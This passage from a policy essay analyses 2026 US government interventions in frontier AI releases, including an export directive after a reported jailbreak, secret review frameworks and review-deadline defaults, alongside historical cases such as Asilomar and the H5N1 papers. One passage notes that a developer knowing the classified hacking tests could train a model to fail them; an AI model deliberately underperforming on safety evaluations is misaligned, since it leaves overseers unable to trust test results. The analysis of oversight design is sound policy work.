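| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so these totals, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), don't show that the network was more persuasive. In the best-known contest, it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. In South Carolina, two industry-linked committees spent $4.8 million supporting a Senate candidate who also lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

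Money may matter more where voters pay less attention. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm that can run issue ads without naming its donors. This doesn't show that any donation changed a law. But on Stigler's account both networks deserve suspicion, because one asks for lighter rules and the other's largest donor could afford stricter rules more easily than a small competitor could. Some of the rules they want may be good, and we can judge each one by asking whether it would still make sense if its sponsors gained nothing from it.

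### Five questions about an order

These failures suggest what to ask when somebody claims to be protecting the public by stopping a release, or by forcing one.

A government order blocking a release is more likely to help the decision if it has legal authority, gives public reasons, treats like cases alike, can be appealed, and expires. A statute that names one responsible agency prevents two agencies from giving contradictory orders, and it gives a court a standard for judging the order. Published reasons let outsiders see whether the order answers a threat or serves a government that wants the model for itself. An order that stops one company while its better-connected competitor releases an equivalent model looks like regulatory capture or revenge. The developer should be able to appeal, and informal pressure works largely because it leaves nothing to appeal against. An official who fears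 blame has little reason ever to lift a ban, so the law should make her defend it again after a fixed time.

The answers concern legitimacy, and an order can pass all five questions and still be wrong, for example because the agency relied on a bad test. But they also matter for correctness, because officials behave differently when they expect someone to check. Suppose a government faces ten real threats a year, and forty occasions when stopping a release would merely be convenient. It always acts on the real threats. If the prospect of review limits it to acting on 5% of the convenient occasions, it issues twelve orders, and ten are justified. If nobody reviews its orders and it acts on half of the convenient occasions, it issues thirty, and only a third are justified.

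Two hypothetical orders show how intervention can help or harm the decision. A company called Alder is about to offer hosted access to a model that can find flaws in hospital infusion pumps. In one country, a statute lets the medical-device regulator delay such releases, and the regulator issues a written order that limits access to the pump makers. It publishes the number of flaws and the repair schedule but not the flaws themselves. Birch, a competitor whose model has the same skill, receives the same order on the same day. Either company can go before a judge within a week, but the order stays in force until the judge rules. The order lapses after 45 days unless the regulator publishes new evidence.

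In another country, an official calls Alder's chief executive, says that only the pump makers should have the model for now, and mentions Alder's bid for a defence contract. Alder complies. Nobody calls Birch, whose founder advises the minister, and Birch opens its model to everyone the following week.

Both officials asked Alder for the same thing, and both requests may have been correct on the evidence, but the first is a legitimate decision while the second is interference. The second also fails to protect patients, because anyone who wants to attack a pump can use Birch's model. Orders should treat equivalent models alike, partly for fairness and partly because an order that leaves one out is usually useless.

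Now suppose the written order depends on information from a spy inside a gang that plans to attack the pumps. Publishing the full reasons for the order could get the spy killed, so the regulator keeps them secret.

| Question | Written order | Telephone call | Secret reasons, closed hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there legal authority? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Are the reasons published? | Yes, except the flaws | No | Only that a threat exists |
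| Are like cases treated alike? | Yes | No | Yes, if a judge checks |
| Can the developer appeal? | Yes | No | Yes, but without seeing all the evidence |
| Does the order expire? | Yes, after 45 days | No | Yes, and it should expire sooner |

If the spy is right, the secret order is correct, but Alder and the public have to take that on trust. Britain has a similar problem in immigration cases involving national security. Since the late 1990s it has let a special advocate with security clearance examine the secret evidence and challenge it before judges, though the advocate generally can't discuss that evidence with the person whose interests are at stake. A government could use the same procedure for AI and publish its reasons once the danger to the spy had passed. A secret order made under those conditions is defensible for days or weeks. If the order's existence is secret and no judge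 ever sees it, it may still be correct, but nobody outside the government can tell it apart from the telephone call.

A government may not have time to hold a hearing if the release is tomorrow. It can issue the order first and hold the hearing afterwards, as the Californian proposal for emergency halts would allow. If it can defend the order only by refusing any later hearing, people have good reason to doubt the order.

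## How the United States government intervened in model releases in 2026

The written order and the telephone call to Alder had real counterparts in the United States in 2026. In June the government ordered one developer to cut off foreign users and asked another to limit a release. In August it finished its rules for reviewing models but did not publish them. But a company made the first important decision of the year on its own.

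### A model for a few dozen organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but judged it too dangerous to offer to the public. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the company gave access to the American government and to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies under a project called Glasswing. The model had reportedly found security holes in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades. No law required Anthropic to limit the release.

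On the public evidence, the decision was correct, since it gave defenders a head start on repairs. It was also timely, because Anthropic made it before anyone outside the company had the model. But Anthropic alone, rather than society collectively, chose who could repair their software first, and a hospital left off the list had no right to an explanation.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). On 2 June he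 signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, in private.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified set of tests to decide whether a model's hacking skills make it a "covered frontier model". The voluntary 30-day review follows, and the developer may choose the first outside users together with officials. In the Federal Register text, the 30 days come before those users get the model, although JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes them as coming before public release. If the users then test the model for two months, the government will see it three months before the public does.

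An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, so it can't by itself compel a private company. Section 3(c) only rules out using the order to create a compulsory licence. It doesn't limit the powers agencies already have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under export-control law without contradicting the order. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer couldn't have sued under section 3(c).

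The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) justifies the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and maintain American leadership. Officials contrasted the order with President Biden's approach, which they called top-down, and said they were working "hand-in-hand with American industry". Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, objected that the order still left companies free to release powerful systems.

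The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar concern in less political terms. It warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted compulsory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous releases. Within two weeks the government had blocked Anthropic's models, but through a different process from the one he wanted.

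### Ninety minutes to comply

In early June, after giving the government a preview, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which was essentially Mythos with added safeguards. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, then reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 voluntarily. Amodei refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" didn't justify taking the models away from everyone.

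On 12 June the Commerce Department issued a directive under its export-control powers, which let it require a licence before certain products or know-how go to foreigners. Anthropic had to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. American export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It could not tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive itself did not order a general shutdown.

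Commerce had previously used export controls mostly on chips and the equipment for making them. It can send an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that a particular product now needs a licence, and had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China. According to the law firm article on Mondaq, the action against Anthropic is consistent with the growing use of these letters and is the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

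White House officials at first told *WIRED* that the models could return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. On 26 June, after two weeks of negotiation, Commerce let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the department lifted the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had blocked the particular jailbreak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that his department "reserves the right to reevaluate".

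Whether the suspension was correct depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. If a day of public access is worth 1 unit, an 18-day suspension loses 18 units. If the jailbreak had a 1% chance of leading to an attack that did 2,000 units of damage before Anthropic fixed it, the suspension avoided an expected loss of 20 units and was just worthwhile. If the chance was 0.1%, the suspension avoided an expected loss of only 2 units and was a mistake. The government has not published an estimate of either the chance or the damage. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said on the day the suspension began that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

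Part of the decision can be judged without the secret evidence. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationalities, it could have obeyed the directive and left the jailbreak open to every US citizen. The directive protected people from the jailbreak only because the company couldn't apply it as written. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect citizenship data, so a second directive of this kind might protect people less.

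The two conditions for bringing the models back are also hard to reconcile. Officials first demanded safeguards that nobody could ever bypass, then accepted a fix for one jailbreak. Either the first condition would have kept useful models off the market for no good reason, or the second let dangerous ones return. New evidence could explain the change, but officials haven't described any.

The government acted quickly once it decided to, and because the models were hosted, access could be cut off the same day. But officials had seen Fable 5 before its release, and a review that worked well would have found the jailbreak then, when a delay would not have disrupted any business. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm with developers in Canada, sued the government over what it called "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Commerce withdrew the directive so soon that a court had little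 time to rule on whether it was lawful.

### Whether the Pentagon's dispute played a part

Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully automated killing or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk. On 5 June, a week before the export directive, Trump signed a memorandum that requires agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their products. Lau and colleagues write that many people thought the memorandum was aimed at Anthropic.

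Officials gave the jailbreak as their reason for the directive, and several facts support them. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had little to gain from a shutdown. Officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before they ordered anything. The NSA reportedly kept its own access to Mythos under a waiver, which suggests that the government did not treat every dealing with the company as a conflict. Commerce also lifted the controls while the company's dispute with the Pentagon was still in court. The view that the directive was a punishment is an inference from its timing and from the fact that Commerce singled out one company.

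The best evidence that the government was not taking revenge on Anthropic is that OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, also faced restrictions that same month. Bad feeling may still have made officials quicker to issue an order and Anthropic slower to agree to a request. Outsiders cannot establish this without the internal messages, but the government would have left much less room for suspicion if it had published its technical reasons.

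### GPT-5.6 and the vetted customers

In late June, OpenAI was about to release its GPT-5.6 models without restricting who could use them. At the White House's request, it agreed to begin with a small set of American companies and organisations that the White House had vetted. Officials reportedly approved access customer by customer. In a leaked memo, Sam Altman called this a departure from the company's "preferred" way of releasing models and hoped for a more "sustainable" arrangement. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July.

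The government needs no special legal authority to make a request. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer and the government are also expected to choose trusted partners together. But officials had until 1 August to design a framework for doing so, and in June they had not finished it. OpenAI therefore agreed to a selection process that did not yet have rules. Two weeks earlier, Commerce had shown what could happen to a company that refused a request, so officials did not need to threaten OpenAI, and none is known to have done so.

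If the models would otherwise have reached the public at the end of June, the delay lasted about two weeks and did little harm. That is short even compared with the seven weeks that a leading model usually stays ahead, and some customers had access throughout. The staged release was sensible if officials had found a serious flaw, but otherwise it was a pointless delay that favoured the companies on the list. Reports mention security concerns without describing them, so the public can't tell whether officials had found such a flaw.

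The administration denies that it approves releases and can point to section 3(c). Its critics reply that it does in practice. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model". Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, said the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the ...". Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in fewer restrictions, but he also knew the officials and their plans better than most critics. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) likewise describes power over access as moving from the companies to the government.

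Both sides can be right. The order created no licence, but a company that can't give its model to a customer until an official agrees effectively needs one. It also lacks the protections that usually come with a licensing law, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

### The framework that stayed secret

The framework might have addressed the critics' concerns. A few days before it was due, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that companies still didn't know, among other things, how a review would work, which models counted as frontier models, or whether taking part was really voluntary. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry representatives would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration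 finalizes AI framework, official says*.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a voluntary test of hacking ability. This would match the order, which concerns cyber capabilities and doesn't mention biological weapons. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get them. The government sent 132 pages, which the group passed to the AI critic Gary Marcus. Marcus wrote in the post *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". A month later, Conner still could not say which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The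 last point matters particularly to Britain, because its testing institute depends on access to American models.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact hacking tests could train a model to fail them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn from them which skills American officials worry about. But the order describes only the tests as classified, not the framework. Officials could keep the tests secret and still publish a deadline, a definition of who is covered and a procedure for complaints, none of which would help an attacker.

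The table applies the five questions about government orders to the three interventions.

| Question | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request on GPT-5.6 | Review framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there legal authority? | Export-control law, in a new use | None needed for a request | Yes, for a voluntary review |
| Are the reasons published? | Only in outline | Only in outline | The aims are, the rules are not |
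| Are like cases treated alike? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can the developer appeal? | Only in court, on narrow grounds | There was no order to appeal against | No known procedure |
| Does it expire? | No announced date; lifted after 18 days | No announced date; ended on 9 July | No known date |

The directive does better than the request on legal authority and appeal, though it did more damage. A company can at least challenge an order in court, but such a challenge has poor prospects because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. Anthropic would have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and it chose to negotiate instead. Four members of the House from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask for the legal basis, which the government should already have provided.

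Whether the government treated developers equally is the hardest question to answer from outside. By 26 June, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 were both available only to vetted American organisations, which looks even-handed. The government gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, but that may be only because Anthropic had refused a request. However, people find jailbreaks in other developers' models too, and the government has not explained why Fable 5's was bad enough to justify a shutdown. The original reason for secrecy is now much weaker, because Anthropic has blocked the jailbreak and a description of it would help attackers very little.

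Developers kept releasing models while the framework was secret. By 19 November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*. Outsiders have no published standard for judging any review these models received.

### A testing body without a director

The most obvious federal body to test models is a small division of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISSI's parent institute access to major models before and after release. The agreements didn't include every frontier developer,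 and the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that in November the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The centre stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular systems behaved, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

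Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. An earlier report is consistent with their account. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. OpenAI consulted both men's offices when it restricted GPT-5.6.

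Critics of the change fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry or the president. Others think that a small office nobody listens to would gain influence, and perhaps money, by moving closer to the president. Proximity does help, because a finding that a model is dangerous is of little use if it reaches the president's advisers a month after the release. But it also makes publication more important, because outsiders who read the centre's original results can see whether a decision followed them. The centre has moved closer to the White House and stopped publishing in the same year, so outsiders have lost that check.

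The centre's funding is easier to fix. A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times what it has now. It would also establish the centre in law for the first time, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would block state laws on the development of models for three years, so several groups that favour regulation oppose it.

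### An accord that leaves release to the companies

Trump preferred promises to laws. On 29 September he signed an accord with leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and called it morally binding. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the companies promised strong internal controls to monitor what their models can do, internal teams to run the controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams. None of these promises gives the government a say over a release.

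Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal work so that America stays ahead in AI. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force therefore has a reason to speed up releases, whereas an agency that breaks into foreign networks has a reason to delay them.

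On 3 December members of the force met the companies and agreed on deadlines. By the end of 2026 each company is to set up its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* adds that the controls will cover cyber and biological safety, and that the companies will coordinate through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

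The dates are an improvement because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is harder to check whether the auditor found anything. The administration had not said by November how it would monitor the companies, and neither the September terms nor the December dates include a penalty or require companies to publish an audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to trust institutions about powerful AI when they could ask for evidence that others can verify. Under the accord, the public would get such evidence only if the companies or the government chose to release it.

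### When the reviewer is late

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants to make the review compulsory. He announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican. He says in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* that "warning signs" are "flashing red" and that the aim is to deploy AI safely, not to stop it. He also argues that private testing organisations can't replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

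The technology news site MeriTalk explains how the review would work. The Commerce Department would write the rules. The developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial change, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to find out whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

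This last provision is the default rule, which determines what happens if an overworked or timid reviewer doesn't respond. A default of release means the model can go out without the reviewer's approval, while a default of withholding means the reviewer can block it without anyone having to give a reason.

Suppose the NSA has 100 models to review, five of which are too dangerous to release. It finishes 80 reviews on time and gets them all right. If the 20 late models are a fair sample, one is dangerous and 19 are safe. Releasing late models by default would then wrongly release one, while withholding them would wrongly withhold 19. The regulator who thinks a disaster is nine times as bad as a success is good would release them, because nine is less than 19. His stricter colleague, whose ratio is 99, would withhold them.

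Late reviews are probably not a fair sample, though, since a suspicious model takes longer to examine. If three of the five dangerous models are among the 20, a default of release produces three wrongful releases. The first regulator counts these as equal to 27 wrongful withholdings, while a default of withholding produces only 17, so he should now favor withholding, as his colleague does. The case for the Act's default therefore depends on why reviews run late. If the cause is a shortage of staff at the NSA, a late model is about as safe as any other and release is defensible, but if reviews run late because the models worry the reviewers, the Act would release the models most likely to be dangerous.

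The calculation also assumes that a model withheld at the deadline is never released. If the reviewers would finish a month later, withholding by default would lose only a month's benefit from each safe model, and both regulators would probably choose it. But the developer can't make the reviewers finish, and missing the deadline has no consequences for them, so an agency that wants a hacking tool to itself could keep a model under review for years. Under a default of release, a developer could instead hand over its documents slowly so that the deadline passes before the review is finished. Starting the review period only when the documents are complete would remove most of the incentive to do this.

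An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, comes closer to withholding models by default. Under the text on congress.wiki, developers would have to comply with certain duties before deploying an advanced system, including giving the Department of Energy detailed information about it. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A developer that didn't cooperate could therefore not gain by waiting. Because the prohibition depends on what the developer has done, it is not quite the same as forbidding release until a reviewer approves.

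One compromise would be to release a delayed model to a few trusted partners but not to the public. This would sacrifice fewer benefits than withholding the model entirely and carry less risk than a full release, and a developer that hosts the model could later revoke access. Open weights need a stricter default because nobody can recall them after release.

On the five questions, the Act would still improve on what happened in June. It would give the review a statutory basis, cover every developer of a covered model and set an end date. But it would assign the review to an agency that has its own use for hacking tools, and a full 60-day review would last longer than a leading model typically stays ahead of its competitors.

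The House has sent the Act to two committees. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, so Gottheimer will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more receptive. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who favours strong rules, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, and cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if these slow development. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. He considers it much harder to override a presidential veto, which takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Narrower measures, such as compulsory incident reporting, might get that many. Until Congress acts, a developer can decline the federal review, though the Commerce Department may respond with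 a letter.

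## What earlier decisions about risky technologies show

Officials in Washington improvised much of what they did in 2026, but scientists, governments and companies had faced similar choices before. In 1974 biologists called for a pause on a new kind of experiment, and almost everyone complied. In 2018 one scientist edited human embryos although his colleagues had agreed that nobody should do so yet. Three other decisions had more mixed results: the publication of research on a dangerous flu virus, American limits on encryption software, and OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2.

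### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s the American biologists Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. The bacterium they used, E. coli, also lives in the human gut. According to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, one fear was that added genes might turn the bacterium into a carrier of cancer.

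In July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that worried its members most, such as giving bacteria new toxins or DNA from animal viruses. The committee couldn't enforce this moratorium, but *The Scientist* describes it as widely accepted. It lasted seven months, until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under rules. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. They included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

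The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. Later experiments suggested that the dangers were smaller than biologists had feared, and by the early 1980s the NIH had relaxed most of the rules. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to this research. Since 1982, people with diabetes have been able to use insulin made by recombinant bacteria.

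The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments was correct on the evidence of the time, although James Watson, who signed the letter calling for it, came to regret it. The pause delayed a limited set of experiments for seven months, and nobody could have recalled a dangerous strain once it had spread. The safety guidelines that followed are harder to defend in full, because they slowed some laboratories for years over dangers that never appeared.

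Any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory could have broken the pause, but there were few of them in 1974, and their leaders knew one another and depended on the same grants. Restraint weakened once researchers had something to gain by being first. Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

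Scholars still argue about whether Asilomar succeeded. Berg argued in 2008 that scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves. The historian Susan Wright has argued that the organisers reduced a political question to one of laboratory safety, which biologists were best placed to answer, and left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Ben Hurlbut, who studies the politics of biology, adds that scientists have since used the memory of Asilomar to claim that they should decide when a new technology needs public debate. A notice on the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) gives the critics some support. In it, the Academy explained that it had chosen the responsible committee for "recognized scholarly competence" and a balance of disciplines, but didn't claim that the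 members represented the public.

Berg is mostly discussing whether the decision was effective, while Wright and Hurlbut are discussing whether it was collective, so both sides can be right. There is also some evidence, though from only one city, that a more collective process would not have led to panic or years of delay. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of local residents to review them. After several months of hearings, the residents recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines and a few extra safeguards.

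### The flu papers that a board withheld and then released

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each reported a version that could travel through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Until then, nobody knew whether the virus could adapt this way.

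Both wanted to publish, and the American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, give two reasons: terrorists might use the information, and more laboratories might take up the research, making an accident more likely. The advice was not binding, but the journals held the papers back.

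Withholding the details would have worked only if health officials could still get them, but there was no secure system for sharing them. In February 2012 a panel convened by the World Health Organization declined to support the redaction, according to MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues*. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers, unpublished data on the natural virus and a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision.

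The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons. Most members thought Fouchier's mutations had not produced a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. The other six thought his altered virus seemed as deadly as the original, and that his paper would soon help someone misuse it. They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority hoped laboratories would watch for the same mutations in wild viruses. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, and that even if it didn't, existing surveillance couldn't catch a contagious strain before it spread.

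Eighteen experts read the same manuscript and disagreed about what it contained. The result also depended on the voting rule. If the board had required a four-fifths majority, the rule that suited the stricter regulator in the earlier example, Fouchier would have needed 15 votes and lost.

It was reasonable for board members to change their minds after three months if the evidence had changed, and some of it had. But Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter to the NIH that officials had arranged the agenda and speakers to favour publication. If he was right, the members' errors were less independent than the 12 to 6 vote suggests. Outsiders can't settle the matter because some of the evidence was secret.

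The board thought its review had come too late, and wrote that officials should deal with such risks early in the research. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The Dutch government also required him to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to an American journal, so it too could block publication. It granted the licence, and both papers appeared by June 2012. Nobody is known to have used them to cause harm, though this is weak evidence that publication was correct. The American government remained uneasy, and from 2014 to 2017 it stopped funding new experiments of this type while it wrote a policy for them.

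### Three edited children

Scientists who met in Washington in December 2015 declared that it would be irresponsible to make heritable changes to human embryos for use in pregnancy until the procedure was safe and had broad public agreement. Heritable changes pass to the resulting person's descendants. The declaration had no legal force, but many countries already had laws or rules against such work.

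In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them immune to HIV. According to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*, he recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. Clinics could already protect the children of such couples by washing the father's sperm, so editing offered very little extra benefit. A benefit that small justifies almost no risk, and He was risking unintended mutations that the girls might pass on, so his decision was wrong on any plausible threshold.

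He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited babies also fits the unilateralist's curse. Thousands of people worked in fertility clinics and gene-editing laboratories, and only one of them had to be unusually optimistic about the procedure for it to go ahead. The model assumes good intentions, though, and DW's *China jails scientists for gene-edited babies* (2019) reports that a Chinese court found He Jiankui and two colleagues had deliberately broken national rules "in seeking fame and wealth".

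On 30 December 2019, 13 months after the announcement, the court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) gives the number of edited babies as three. The court found that he had forged approvals from ethics boards. The trial was closed and the account comes from state media, so it is hard to check whether anyone in authority had known. Several American scientists certainly knew or suspected what he was planning. Some told him not to do it, but none stopped him, and no office was responsible for receiving warnings.

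In 2019 a group of prominent scientists called for a worldwide moratorium of several years on implanting edited embryos, but governments did not agree on one. China made implanting them a specific crime in 2021. No further birth of an edited child had been confirmed by the end of 2025. He Jiankui's prison sentence may have deterred others, or few people may have wanted to try. Restraint is likely to become harder to maintain, since American start-ups began raising money in 2025 to develop embryo editing.

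### Encryption as a munition

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that he needed a licence for the program, his instructions in English and his academic paper. The department dropped its claim to the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

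The government had a serious reason for the controls. Its spies read foreign messages, and an official told the court that better encryption would hide the plans of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers. Outsiders could not judge how much intelligence the controls saved, because the successes were secret. The drawbacks were easier to see. American companies sold weakened versions of their software abroad, and in 1995 a French student took eight days to break a message protected by one of them. Foreign programmers could also write strong encryption themselves. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

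The export rules also covered encryption code on a floppy disk but exempted the same code printed in a book, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, had already printed its code as a book so that volunteers abroad could scan it.

In 1996 a district judge ruled that Bernstein's code was speech protected by the First Amendment. According to SAN (2026), this ruling pushed President Clinton to move commercial encryption to the Commerce Department late that year, under far lighter restrictions. The move changed little for Bernstein, who still needed a licence to put his program online. Officials could refuse any licence they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, but after a referral there was no time limit, so an applicant could wait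 indefinitely without being refused. No court could review the final decision.

Two of the three appeal judges found in May 1999 that this was unconstitutional. In September the court withdrew their ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but in January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department exempted publicly available source code, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The case ended on a technicality a few years later, without a final appeal ruling. Bernstein's lawyers deserve some of the credit for the exemption, but software companies had also lobbied for years, and foreign competition had made the controls look pointless.

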